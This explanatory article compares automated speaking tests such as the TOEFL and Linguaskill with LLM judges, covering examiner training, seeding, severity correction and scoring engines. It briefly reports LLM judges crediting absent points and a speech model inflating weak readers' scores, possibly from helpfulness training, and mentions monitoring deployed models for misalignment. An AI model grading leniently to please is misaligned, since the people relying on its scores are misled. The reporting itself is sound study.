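# What Automated Speaking Assessment Teaches About Trusting AI Judges

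## What are automated speaking tests and LLM judges, and why compare them?

An automated speaking test records a person talking and uses software to score how well they speak. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to evaluate open-ended answers, usually ones written by another AI system. Testing organisations have run automated speaking tests for more than two decades. AI developers have used LLM judges for only a few years but now rely on them for many tasks. Both do work that used to need a trained person because there is no answer key, since two good answers to the same question can have hardly a sentence in common.

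### From a spoken answer to a university place

The TOEFL iBT is a test that applicants take to show universities that their English is good enough. ETS, the American organisation that runs it, introduced a new version on 21 January 2026. The new speaking section has eleven short tasks, in which the candidate repeats seven sentences and then answers four questions from a recorded interviewer. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample interview about city life, where the interviewer's third question is whether people who live in cities lead more interesting lives, and why.

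Suppose a candidate talks for most of a minute. She says yes, there are more jobs and concerts, though her cousin in a village seems happy enough. The recording goes to ETS, whose rubric (a written description of what earns each score) runs from 0 to 5. A strong answer addresses the question and develops it, keeps up a conversational pace, is easy to understand, and uses a good range of vocabulary and grammar. ETS's scoring engine, trained on answers that people had scored, measures features of the recording such as speaking rate and pronunciation and calculates a score from them.

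If it comes to 4, ETS adds that to the scores for the other ten tasks to get a total out of 55. It then converts the total, adjusting for the difficulty of that test version, into a band from 1 to 6 in half-point steps.

The university then decides how to use the score, usually by setting a minimum. *A Revised TOEFL iBT?* (Crandall, 2020) gives an invented example on the older score scale. University X required 80 points overall and at least 18 in every section. An applicant scored 17 in speaking on one date, which was below the minimum, and 19 on another, which met it. Admissions staff can apply such a rule without hearing the applicant's answers. That may be why speakers at a recent admissions conference told universities to ask why a test uses AI and to keep people accountable for the decision, as reported in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026).

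### From a chatbot's answer to a verdict

A chatbot's developer might ask it a science question and get back a paragraph. The developer then gives an LLM judge the question, the paragraph and a checklist of ten points, and the judge answers yes or no for each point. The yeses add up to a score, and the answer passes if the score reaches a pass mark. The developer uses a checklist because the paragraph may make six correct points and miss four, so marking the whole paragraph right or wrong would be too crude.

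In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) ran this procedure on 210 written answers to 15 science questions. Zhu constructed the answers instead of collecting them from a chatbot in ordinary use, and so knew in advance which of the ten points each one contained. When an answer lacked a point, Zhu often included a sentence that made a different claim about the same sub-topic. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic.

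For 30 of the answers, the judge's output did not contain ten clear verdicts. On the other 180, the judge was wrong about fewer than one checklist line in twenty, and nearly all its errors were too lenient. It credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of the points that were present. Small errors like these can change whether an answer near the pass mark passes. With the mark at six points out of ten, one pass-or-fail decision in ten was wrong.

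The two procedures have matching parts:

| Part | Speaking test (TOEFL, 2026) | LLM judge (Zhu's experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A recorded answer to an interviewer | A written answer to a science question |
| Rubric | Descriptions of scores from 0 to 5 | Ten yes-or-no checklist lines |
| Rater | ETS's scoring engine, with people in support | Claude Haiku 4.5 with a fixed instruction |
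| Score | A band from 1 to 6, based on eleven answers | A total from 0 to 10 for one answer |
| Decision | The university accepts or refuses the applicant's English | The answer passes or fails |

The comparison is inexact in one respect. Zhu treats the response as the examinee, so the object being measured is a single piece of text. A university wants to assess the speaker rather than any single recording, and it uses her eleven answers as a sample of what she can do. A developer choosing between two chatbots likewise wants to know what each one can do, so one answer about photosynthesis is only one task in a much longer test.

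### What a score stands for

Raters can't directly observe a person's proficiency in English or the quality of an explanation. They have to infer it from a minute of sound or a paragraph of text, and the score is that inference. Testers call what a score is meant to measure the construct. *Computer Estimation of Spoken Language Skills* (Bernstein, Todic and colleagues, 2000) defined it as a hypothesis about the trait that a test's designers want to measure. In a driving test, for example, the examiner watches half an hour of turning and parking, but the construct is safe driving, including at night and with no examiner in the car.

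Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI face the same problem and should learn from the social sciences how to handle it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe the steps as going from a loose idea to a precise definition, then to a scoring procedure, and finally to a score. For the chatbot, the loose idea might be "a good explanation", the definition "an answer that makes these ten points", the procedure a judge with a checklist, and the score a 7. Each step can lose part of the original idea. This definition, for example, leaves out the order of the points, so a judge that applies the checklist perfectly will still pass an answer that makes all ten in an order too confusing to follow.

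Similar gaps are a concern for the TOEFL. The rubric requires an interview answer to address the question. Manna and colleagues list example features for scoring such answers, which cover pace, pauses, pronunciation, vocabulary, grammar and coherence. None of these directly checks whether the candidate answered the interviewer's question, though the engine may well use other features.

Reliability is the extent to which a score would stay the same with another rater, another task or another day. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. The applicant to University X scored 17 and then 19, but two scores aren't enough to tell whether she improved between the two dates or the test gave inconsistent results.

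Severity is steadier, as when one of two teachers marks every essay in a pile half a grade lower than the other does. They agree about who wrote the best essay but disagree about who passed. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) points out that language models can likewise rank answers alike while some mark harder than others. Zhu's judge was lenient by about half a checklist point per answer.

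We can tell that a rater is severe only by comparing its scores with some standard. Testers often use the average of several human scores, called a consensus score, so that one rater's quirks count for less. De Jong and Bernstein (2001), in *Relating phonepass scores overall scores to the council of europe framework*, used a similar measure. Three people independently rated recordings of 121 speakers, and the researchers reconciled their judgments into one rating to compare with the machine's. A consensus score is still opinion, and if all the raters dislike the same accent, averaging will not remove that bias. Zhu did not need a consensus score because he built each answer to specification. Speaking tests ultimately rely on human raters because nobody can build a speaker whose proficiency is known in advance.

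Validity is the extent to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. A restaurant that hired cooks by a spelling test could mark the test with perfect consistency and still hire bad cooks. Bernstein and colleagues warned in 2000 that a reliable score "may just be a consistent measure of the wrong thing". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same warning about LLM judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, and turned it into a two-part test. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first part scored only 0.319 on the second, so they often kept their verdict when the quality had changed.

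### How machines came to score speech

Automated speaking tests have largely moved from scoring predictable speech to scoring unpredictable speech. In the late 1990s Ordinate, a Californian company, developed PhonePass, a test that people took over the telephone in about ten minutes. Callers read sentences aloud, repeated others, gave the opposites of words and gave short answers to questions, so their words were mostly predictable. The test ended with two open questions, which the system did not score. It recorded 30 seconds of each answer so that anyone who used the scores could listen.

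Bernstein and colleagues limited PhonePass to measuring "facility in spoken English", meaning the ability to follow everyday speech and reply intelligibly at a conversational pace. They left out persuasiveness, social skill and subtle inference. In a sample of 288 candidates, the machine's overall scores agreed with pooled human judgments about as well as a single human rater's scores did. The education company Pearson now runs the test under the name Versant.

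ETS built a system named SpeechRater to score spontaneous speech. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) dates its first operational use to 2006. Other accounts sometimes give a date of about 2008, probably because Xi, Higgins and colleagues described the first version that year in *Automated Scoring of Spontaneous Speech Using SpeechRater v1.0* (2008). SpeechRater scored TOEFL Practice Online, a rehearsal for the real test, where a wrong score did the candidate little harm.

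ETS did not use it in the real test for another thirteen years. Its reason, stated in a presentation (ETS, 2009), was that no automated scoring could yet evaluate content and meaning at the level of the TOEFL's harder speaking tasks. *Exploring Content Features for Automated Speech Scoring* (Xie, Evanini and Zechner, 2012) reported that automated systems still scored spontaneous speech mainly on pronunciation, fluency, vocabulary and usage, and hardly at all on content.

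SpeechRater joined the official TOEFL on 1 August 2019. According to Crandall, SpeechRater and a human rater then both scored every speaking answer, and the human score carried more weight. In the 2026 version, the AI engine scores speaking answers, and human ratings are used to train it and provide oversight, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025). Manna and colleagues add that people step in where the engine's confidence is low. This implies that the engine now does most of the scoring, though ETS gives no percentage in either document. PhonePass left open answers to human listeners, but the engine now scores them, including a candidate's opinions about city life.

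### What LLM judges do now

LLM judges also began as substitutes for human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues quote an early proposal to use GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans" in evaluating chatbots. Their most familiar job is still grading evaluations. A developer asks several models thousands of open-ended questions and has an LLM judge score the answers, because scoring them would take people weeks.

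The same verdicts also serve as rewards in training, as the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines this in a training method called GRPO. The model being trained writes a group of answers to one question, the judge scores each answer, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Severity matters much less here than it does to University X. If a judge marks every answer in the group one point too low, the differences between the scores don't change, and the model learns the same thing. The model can't learn from a judge that gives every answer in the group the same mark.

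The third job is to watch AI systems that are already in use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has models read real conversations and look at how users respond, to find cases where a deployed model did something wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's main ways of checking whether its models behave as intended.

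Language testers ran into many of the problems of machine scoring before users of LLM judges did, and they kept records of what happened with real candidates, so their findings are worth studying. But the comparison could mislead, because ETS trains its engine on human-scored answers and checks it against human raters, whereas an LLM judge often starts with a written instruction and perhaps a few examples. A model in training can also receive many thousands of verdicts from one judge and shift a little towards whatever that judge rewards, while a candidate takes the TOEFL only a handful of times.

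Even the statistics used for speaking tests may not carry over to LLM judges. From the judge's verdicts, Zhu computed a standard measure of a test's internal consistency (roughly, whether answers that satisfy one checklist line tend to satisfy the others). The result was 0.52, which a tester might well take as a sign of a poor judge. But verdicts with no errors also gave 0.52. The figure was low mostly because Zhu had mixed the ten points almost at random in the answers.

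## How are human examiners trained, monitored and corrected?

Testing organisations had to manage human raters long before they had machines to score speech. They still do, because human scores train the machines and are the standard for checking them. Cambridge's Linguaskill, an online English test for colleges and employers, is a good example because its rules are public. Its speaking section has five parts, ranging from reading sentences aloud to giving a one-minute presentation. Software marks some of the recordings, and examiners (trained and certified human raters) mark the rest. *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (Xu, Brenchley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules for examiners as they stood in June 2020.

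### Becoming an examiner

An English teacher who wants to mark Linguaskill needs a degree or the equivalent, a recognised language-teaching qualification, good English, and proof of substantial teaching experience in the last two years. If Cambridge approves her, she gets access to an online portal with marking instructions and sample recordings, each with its mark and detailed comments explaining it. She then has 30 days to pass a certification test.

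The test consists of recordings that experienced examiners have already marked. Cambridge averages their marks, adjusts for how harsh each examiner tends to be, and uses the result as the approved mark. The teacher passes if at least 80% of her marks fall within 0.5 of the approved ones, on a scale from 0 to 6. If she fails, she can try once more with a different version. If she fails again, Cambridge closes her access to the portal, and she has to wait 12 months before reapplying.

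The rule is good at catching people whose marks are inconsistent, but it can miss people who are consistently harsh. A teacher who marked every recording exactly half a mark too low would get a perfect result on the certification test, and could then mark every candidate half a mark too low.

Once certified, she joins the pool and starts marking real candidates. Cambridge continuously analyses examiners' marks for signs of bias, inconsistency or failure to follow the rules. If the analysis flags her marking, staff investigate and remove her from the pool if they find it unsatisfactory. Every two years she must certify again, with new training material and a new test.

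Some organisations check examiners much more often than every two years. ETS also runs the TOEIC, a test of English that employers use in hiring and promotion. *How ETS Scores the TOEIC Speaking and Writing Test Responses* (Everson and Hines, 2010) describes a short calibration test that certified raters had to pass every time they logged in. Raters who switched to another type of question during the day had to pass another calibration test. Anyone who failed twice could not score that day and had to review the training materials before the next session.

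### Checking examiners while they mark

Examiners may take more care over a test than over routine marking, so testing organisations slip answers with known marks into their ordinary work. *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, an official guide to England's main school exams, calls this seeding. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose real student answers and agree on a mark for each. The marking software then mixes these "seeds" in at random, and the examiner can't tell which they are.

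The British Council uses the same method in Aptis, its English test for organisations. According to the *Aptis General Technical Manual* (O'Sullivan, Dunlea and colleagues), examiners get a seed when they begin marking a task, and seeds then make up about 5% of what they mark. Suppose the agreed mark for a seed is 4 out of 5, and an examiner gives it 2. Aptis allows a difference of only one mark, so the software immediately suspends her from that task. She has to listen to the answer again, without seeing the agreed mark, and send a senior examiner a written explanation of where she went wrong. If the explanation is convincing, the senior examiner lifts the suspension. If it isn't, the suspended examiner has to review the answer again or do some retraining.

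Her mistake doesn't hurt the candidate. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a study of school exams in England, notes that the senior examiners' mark on a seed is the one that counts towards the student's result.

But seeds tend to be easy to mark. Two senior markers score each proposed Aptis seed independently, and the British Council keeps it only if they agree exactly. This is sensible, since it would be unfair to suspend an examiner over an answer that senior markers disagree about, but it also means that seeds include few borderline answers, which examiners find hardest. In a pilot study, 23 examiners' marks for speaking seeds had an average correlation of 0.94 with the agreed marks and 0.89 with one another. O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that the correlations between examiners would probably be lower for ordinary answers. Seeds are therefore much more useful for detecting when an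 examiner has gone badly wrong than for checking how she handles difficult cases.

The one-mark tolerance also misses consistent small errors, as Linguaskill's certification test does. An examiner who always marks one point low will never fail a seed. However, the British Council reviews every examiner's seed results each month, and should notice if the marks are all one point low.

ETS added live supervision. Each TOEIC scoring leader oversaw up to eight raters, could see their scores as they came in, and phoned each of them during the day. Two raters independently scored a sample of answers to each question type. If their scores for an answer differed by two levels, a senior rater decided the final score. Raters could also decline to score an answer that was hard to hear or interpret and pass it to someone more senior.

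### How trained examiners still go wrong

Ratings often depend heavily on who gives them. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005), a study of a German university-entrance test, cites a review of 79 earlier studies covering many kinds of ratings. On average, 37% of the variation in scores in those studies came from the raters, either because some were harsher overall or because they reacted differently to particular people. For qualities that raters had to infer, such as overall achievement, the figure was 49%.

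Halo occurs when an examiner's overall impression of a candidate influences scores that should be separate. An examiner who enjoys a candidate's confident delivery may mark her grammar too high. Halo can also carry over from one answer to the next, so that a strong start raises the marks for later answers.

ETS dealt with the second kind of halo by splitting each candidate's TOEIC speaking test among at least three raters, and typically about ten, none of whom knew how the candidate had done elsewhere. Aptis uses a different examiner for each of its four speaking tasks. Using several examiners also reduces the effect of a harsh one, because a candidate who draws one will probably draw some lenient ones too. But it can't stop an examiner's opinion of the delivery in an answer from affecting her opinion of the grammar in that same answer.

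Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. A cautious examiner might give nearly everyone a 3 or a 4 out of 6. Her marks would seldom be far from the approved ones, so a tolerance rule might never flag her, but her marks would do little to distinguish excellent candidates from struggling ones. When Eckes examined the writing section of the German test, about a quarter of the raters' scores varied less than expected, which could be a sign of central tendency or halo. None of the speaking raters showed this pattern.

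Drift is a change over time in how a rater applies the scale. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of the writing paper in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so how they marked one exam did not reliably predict how they would mark the next. The study covered writing, but there is no obvious reason to expect speaking examiners to be steadier. This suggests that examiners who are certified every two years need the monitoring that Cambridge does between certifications.

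### What training changes and what it leaves

Davis (2014), in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, tested how much training contributes. Twenty experienced English teachers each scored 100 recorded TOEFL answers in each of four sessions, spread over about three weeks. For the first session, they had only some example answers with their scores and had not seen the rubric. Before the other three sessions, they studied the rubric, went through examples with explanations, and practised scoring answers, learning the official reference score after each attempt.

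Surprisingly, the teachers' severity and self-consistency already met the standard typical of working raters on real tests in the first session. They had apparently learned most of what they needed to know about the scale from a handful of scored examples, though they were experienced teachers and novices might have needed more.

Training then brought the teachers' scores closer to one another and to the reference scores. It changed their severity very little, according to the dissertation of the same title. Extra experience after training also made little difference, although agreement with the reference scores kept rising somewhat. All 20 teachers took the training, so practice may explain part of the improvement between the first two sessions, though the small gains from later practice are some evidence against that.

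Raters who were more accurate and consistent listened to the examples more often and took longer to decide. This care may have made them more accurate, or people who judge well may also tend to be careful. Either way, keeping examples within reach takes little effort, and ETS required TOEIC raters to review theirs before each session and after every break.

Davis also asked the teachers to describe their thinking as they scored some of the answers. After training, they talked more about how candidates developed a topic, as the training had told them to. But the better and worse raters did not obviously differ in how often they mentioned particular features of language, so an examiner can evidently give a sensible account of what she noticed and still give the wrong score.

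Each score also correlated slightly with the one the same teacher had given just before. Davis suspected that people judge speech by comparing it with other examples instead of applying a fixed rule. If so, the teachers should have found it easier to tell two similar answers apart when they heard them as a pair, but they did worse that way. Many found it hard to keep the first recording in mind while listening to the second, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Davis was right.

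Training can also reduce the influence of factors unrelated to the candidate. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained people scored 112 speech samples. About 20% of the variation in their scores was partly due to their own backgrounds and attitudes. Brief online training sharply reduced this influence, at least in the short run. Familiarity with a candidate's accent can also sway a rater, which can make scoring less fair between groups of speakers.

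Differences in severity are harder to train away. Eckes cites several studies, including one by Lumley and McNamara from 1995, that found clear differences between raters even after training. Tim McNamara, a language-testing researcher, concluded from this in 1996 that training should aim to make each rater consistent, and that testers should otherwise "accept variability in stable rater characteristics as a fact of life" and compensate for it. If a rater is consistently severe, scores can be adjusted once the size of the difference is known.

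### Correcting for severity

Testers usually make this correction with the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that separates a speaker's ability from the examiner's severity and the task's difficulty. Take any two neighbouring scores on the scale, such as 3 and 4. The model gives the log odds of the higher one:

log (chance of higher score ÷ chance of lower score) = ability − severity − task difficulty − threshold

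The odds are one chance divided by the other, so 80% against 20% gives odds of 4. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds lets us add and subtract the different influences, which the model measures in units called logits. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move up from one score to the next. For example, the step from 4 to 5 may be harder than the step from 1 to 2.

Suppose there are only two scores, pass and fail. A speaker has an ability of 1, and the task difficulty and threshold are both 0. A lenient examiner has a severity of −0.5, so the log odds of a pass are 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, which gives odds of about 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance of passing. A severe examiner has a severity of +0.5, so the log odds are 0.5, which gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance. The choice of examiner alone changes the speaker's chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

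To correct scores, testers run the calculation in reverse. Suppose Ana does many such tasks for the lenient examiner and passes 82% of them, while Ben does them for the severe examiner and passes 62%. Ana's log odds are 1.5, and subtracting the half logit she gained from the lenient examiner leaves an ability of 1. Ben's log odds are 0.5, and adding the half logit he lost to the severe examiner also gives 1. With an examiner of average severity, both would pass about 73% of the time. This adjusted figure is called a fair average, and Cambridge uses fair averages as the approved marks in its certification test.

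The method works the same way on longer scales. With possible scores of 0, 1 and 2, and thresholds of −1 and +1, a speaker with an ability of 1 would average 1.57 from the lenient examiner and 1.21 from the severe one. The speaker's fair average is 1.40.

Nobody knows the severities in advance, so software estimates them together with abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This works only if examiners' marking overlaps. If one examiner marked only candidates in Lisbon and another marked only candidates in Osaka, low marks from Osaka could mean a harsh examiner or weaker candidates, and the software could not separate the two.

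Eckes applied the model to the TestDaF, a test for foreign applicants to German universities. Two raters marked each performance, and all the raters were experienced teachers whom the test's organisers had trained, licensed and monitored. In the writing section, one essay averaged 4.33, just short of the 4.5 needed for level 5, the highest. One of its raters was the most severe in the group. Adjusted for rater severity, the essay's fair average was 4.65, enough for level 5. Another essay reached level 5 with an average of exactly 4.50 from two very lenient raters, but its fair average was only 4.03.

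The speaking results were no better. The most severe of the 31 speaking raters was 2.85 logits harsher than the most lenient. With that gap, a speaker with an 80% chance of the higher score from the most lenient rater would have only about a 19% chance from the most severe. Using fair averages would have changed the level of 231 of the 1,348 candidates (17.1%), raising 208 and lowering 23. The TestDaF has since adopted fair averages for its official scores, and it now gives more weight to each rater's own consistency than to agreement between raters.

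Some groups of examiners differ less. When the British Council tried out new Aptis rating scales, 49 raters each marked 30 spoken answers. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that only five were more than one logit harsher or more lenient than average, and that three marked too erratically or too predictably to fit the statistical model well.

The correction assumes that an examiner is always equally severe, but in about 15% of rater-task pairings in the TestDaF speaking test, the rater was noticeably harsher or more lenient than their overall severity predicted, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A single adjustment can't fix the marks of someone who is harsh on one task and generous on another. Severity can also drift, so last year's estimate may be wrong this year. And zero severity is the average severity of the examiners in the analysis, so if they are all too harsh, the fair averages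 will be too low.

### How closely examiners agree

Cambridge has measured how well Linguaskill examiners agree, using the intraclass correlation coefficient. This is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between candidates rather than from the examiners. With a value of 1, you could predict any examiner's marks exactly from another's.

In the study that Xu and colleagues report, five randomly chosen examiners all marked the same 60 candidates. For a single examiner, the coefficient ranged from 0.84 for the interview, where candidates give short answers about themselves, to 0.91 for the final part, where they give opinions on five related questions. It was 0.91 for the whole test. In a later study, three examiners independently marked 204 tests, and the whole-test coefficient was 0.90. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.75 to 0.90 are good and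 higher values are excellent.

These results are strong, and far better than we would expect from the 37% rater share in the general review. But they slightly overstate how well the examiners agree, because the 60 candidates ranged widely in proficiency and it is easy to agree that a fluent speaker is better than a beginner. If the candidates had been close to one level, the same disagreements would have produced a lower coefficient. Some versions of the coefficient also ignore consistent differences in severity between examiners, and Xu and colleagues do not specify which version Cambridge used.

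It is also odd that the whole-test figure is no higher than the figure for the best single part, since averaging five marks should cancel out a lot of error. If each examiner's errors had been independent from part to part, the whole-test coefficient would have been around 0.97 by a rough calculation. It was probably lower because the same examiners marked all five parts, so each examiner's severity, and perhaps their impression of earlier answers, affected marks throughout the test. This is a good argument for splitting a candidate's answers between examiners, as Aptis and the TOEIC do.

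The quality of human marking matters even more once a machine learns from it. Xu and colleagues argue that Linguaskill's software cannot outperform the best examiners whose marks it learned from. They may be too pessimistic about random errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of marks, but they are probably right about biases the examiners share. Breakspear warns in *Considerations in the development and validation of automated speaking assessment* that machine scoring is likely to amplify flaws in human ratings. Breakspear's team at the British Council was developing an automatically scored placement test for Chinese teenagers. The team gave its examiners extensive training and weekly feedback, and had at least three of them mark every answer. It then used the many-facet Rasch model to reduce bias in the marks before training the machine on them.

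## How does a machine turn speech into a score?

A testing organisation that trusts its examiners' marks can use them to train software to score new recordings. Developers build this software in four main ways, which differ mostly in the input to the grader, the part of the system that assigns the score.

| Design | What the grader receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature engine | Measurements such as speech rate and pause length | Anything its designers did not measure |
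| Audio network | The recording | Much of the content, grammar and vocabulary |
| Text LLM | A transcript and a rubric | Pronunciation, intonation and most pauses |
| Speech LLM | The recording and a rubric | Nothing in principle, but it may make little use of the sound |

### Scoring speech from measurements

ETS's SpeechRater is a feature engine. In this design, speech recognition software first converts the recording into words and marks when each word starts and ends. A second program uses the words and timings to calculate features, such as how fast the candidate spoke. A statistical formula then turns the features into a score.

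Suppose the TOEFL candidate who was asked about city life says this in ten seconds, with the length of each silence in brackets:

*I think yes (0.6 s) because there are more jobs and concerts (0.9 s) but my cousin in a village (1.0 s) seems quite happy there.*

A test taker who says 20 words in 10 seconds has a speech rate of 2 words per second. If her silences add up to 2.5 seconds, her pause ratio is 25%. If the pauses split her answer into runs of 3, 7, 6 and 4 words, her average run is 5 words. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) uses these definitions to score fluency, and counts a silence as a pause only if it lasts about a quarter of a second or more.

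A simple grader might use this formula, with made-up weights:

score = 2 + speech rate + (0.2 × average run) − (4 × pause ratio)

Her score is 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 4. In a real system, software finds the weights that bring the scores closest to examiners' marks on a large set of recordings. Real systems also use many more features, and some combine them in more complicated ways than addition.

Testers can easily check a formula like this. If the candidate complains about her score, they can tell her that a quarter of her answer was silence. But the formula covers only what its designers chose to measure. In *Developing a digital tool for L2 speaking assessment in low-resourced languages*, Hilden, Kuronen and colleagues (2025) found that pauses inside phrases lowered listeners' fluency ratings of Finnish and Swedish learners. They left the position of pauses out of their automatic system because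 software has trouble detecting it. The formula above also ignores where pauses fall. It would give the candidate the same score if her one-second pause came in the middle of a phrase, between "a" and "village", where listeners would probably find it more disruptive.

### How a wrong word reaches the score

Speech recognition makes mistakes, and their effect depends on what the grader measures. Suppose the recogniser outputs "cushion" instead of "cousin". The number of words and their timings stay the same, so the score is still 4. Now suppose it leaves out the short words "are" and "a", which the candidate did say. She appears to have said only 18 words, so her speech rate falls to 1.8, her average run falls to 4.5, and her score drops to 3.7.

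The transcription error "cushion" would do more harm in a system that also checked vocabulary, grammar or relevance, because those checks would use a transcript about a happy cushion in a village.

In *Impact of ASR Performance on Free Speaking Language Assessment* (2018), Knill, Gales and colleagues measured these effects using recordings from BULATS, a business English test. They scored the same 226 speakers with two recognisers. One had a word error rate of 47.5%, meaning its wrong, missing and added words equalled nearly half the number of words spoken. The other's was 30.4%.

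Surprisingly, the better recogniser didn't improve the scores. With either recogniser, the machine's scores correlated at 0.854 with those of expert examiners. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The grader used 33 features, mostly measures of timing and loudness, which can remain useful even when the recogniser gets many words wrong. The researchers also trained the grader separately on each recogniser's output, so it could adjust to that recogniser's usual mistakes.

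The choice of recogniser mattered more once grammar features were added. With the better recogniser, these features raised the correlation to 0.865, but with the worse one they lowered it to 0.847. So adding grammar to what a test measures can make its scores less accurate if the transcripts are poor. The better recogniser also made off-topic answers easier to detect.

Recognition errors affect feedback to learners most, because feedback is about particular words, so the errors can't average out. Even the better recogniser got 29% of mispronounced words wrong, compared with 23% of all words. An app could easily correct a learner for a grammar mistake that the recogniser had made. Knill and colleagues found that limiting feedback to words the recogniser was very confident about cut the error rate for mispronounced words from 29% to 7%, but by a rough calculation from their figures, this also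 left out about half of those words.

The errors also fall mainly on weaker speakers. The better recogniser's error rate was 44% for beginners and 21% for the most advanced group.

Recognisers have improved since 2018, but they still make mistakes on difficult recordings. In *Automatic Assessment of Conversational Speaking Tests*, McKnight, Civelekoğlu and colleagues studied a test in which health workers act out a consultation with someone playing the patient. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 28.5% and often produced words nobody had said when a segment was short or mostly silent. In the Finnish and Swedish project, the machine's scores agreed with human scores more closely than human scores agreed with one another on every scale except vocabulary and grammar. Hilden and colleagues suggest that recognition errors may explain the exception.

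### Learning from the recording itself

An audio network works directly from the recording instead of a transcript. A common one, wav2vec 2.0, first learns from large amounts of speech that nobody has transcribed or scored. Developers hide parts of the recordings and train the network to identify what belongs there, which requires it to learn a lot about how speech sounds. They then train it further on recordings that examiners have scored.

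The network represents each moment of speech as a long list of numbers, and nobody can easily say what any one number means, so testers can't explain a score as they could with the formula. But the network can pick up qualities that nobody thought to measure. Hilden and colleagues found that graders using these lists outperformed graders using hand-made features for both Finnish and Swedish.

An audio network has more trouble with what a candidate says. McKnight and colleagues compared one with a text network they had trained on transcripts and marks. The correlation with human scores was 0.600 for the text network, 0.588 for the audio network, and 0.644 for the two combined. This suggests that each network used information the other lacked, although combining any two imperfect graders tends to cancel some of their random errors.

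They also trained a text network on only the words of the person playing the patient. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.356 with the candidate's real ones, perhaps because the "patient" repeats and simplifies more when the candidate is struggling. The result shows that a grader can predict scores fairly well from evidence it should not use.

### Reading a transcript against a rubric

A text LLM can grade a transcript without training on examiners' marks. *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs* (Bannò, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen 2.5 72B on a public collection of English speaking tests. The rubric was the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which describes what learners can do at each level from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced).

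For each answer, the researchers asked the model about ten aspects of language, such as vocabulary range and coherence. The prompt listed the level descriptions as lettered options, and the model had to choose the best match. The researchers used the probability it gave to each option, not just its top choice. Suppose it gave 20% to B1 (worth 3 points), 50% to B2 (4 points) and 30% to C1 (5 points). The score would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. Because language models sometimes favour an option for its position in the list, the researchers repeated this with the options in three different orders and averaged the results.

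On 300 tests, the final scores had a correlation of 0.761 with human scores, compared with 0.727 for an older text network trained on 6,640 marked tests. The newer model did well without receiving any sound because learners with good grammar and a wide vocabulary usually speak clearly too, so a transcript is a good guide to their overall level. It is a much worse guide for a candidate with excellent grammar whom listeners can hardly understand.

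Bannò and colleagues left pronunciation out of their ten aspects because text doesn't contain it. They kept fluency, since a transcript can show some hesitations and repetitions, though not how long a silence lasted.

Transcripts can still carry some accidental information about pronunciation. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, trained a text network on the reading part of Linguaskill. Its correlation with examiners' marks was 0.771, even though two people who read the same sentence aloud correctly should get identical transcripts. The recogniser probably makes more mistakes when a candidate pronounces words badly, so the network can use those mistakes as a clue. That is reasonable if her pronunciation was unclear, but unfair if the recogniser had too little training on her accent.

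Some researchers describe in the prompt how the speech sounds. *Read to Hear* (2025) gives a text LLM phonetic symbols and the length of each pause along with the words, as Uehara explains. On one set of recordings, the model's fluency scores correlated with human scores at 0.650. Adding the detailed guidelines that the human raters had used did not always help the model. On these recordings the correlation fell to 0.543, although the paper also reports cases where the guidelines helped.

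### Giving the recording to a language model

A speech LLM should combine the strengths of the other designs. An audio encoder converts the recording into the same kind of number lists that the language model uses for words, so the model can process the recording and the written instructions together. How well it scores depends heavily on tuning, which is further training on recordings with human marks.

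In *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned speech LLM, Qwen2-Audio. They gave it 5,000 recordings of Mandarin speakers reading English sentences aloud and asked for scores from 0 to 10. Its fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.053 with human scores, so they were nearly useless for telling fluent readers from hesitant ones.

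The model's scores were also within two points of the human score 89.5% of the time. Both facts can be true because the model gave nearly everyone a 7, 8 or 9, and most of the human scores were fairly high too. It scored weak readers far too high. People had given 863 of the recordings 6 or less for accuracy, and the model gave none of them a score that low. Parikh and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may discourage low scores.

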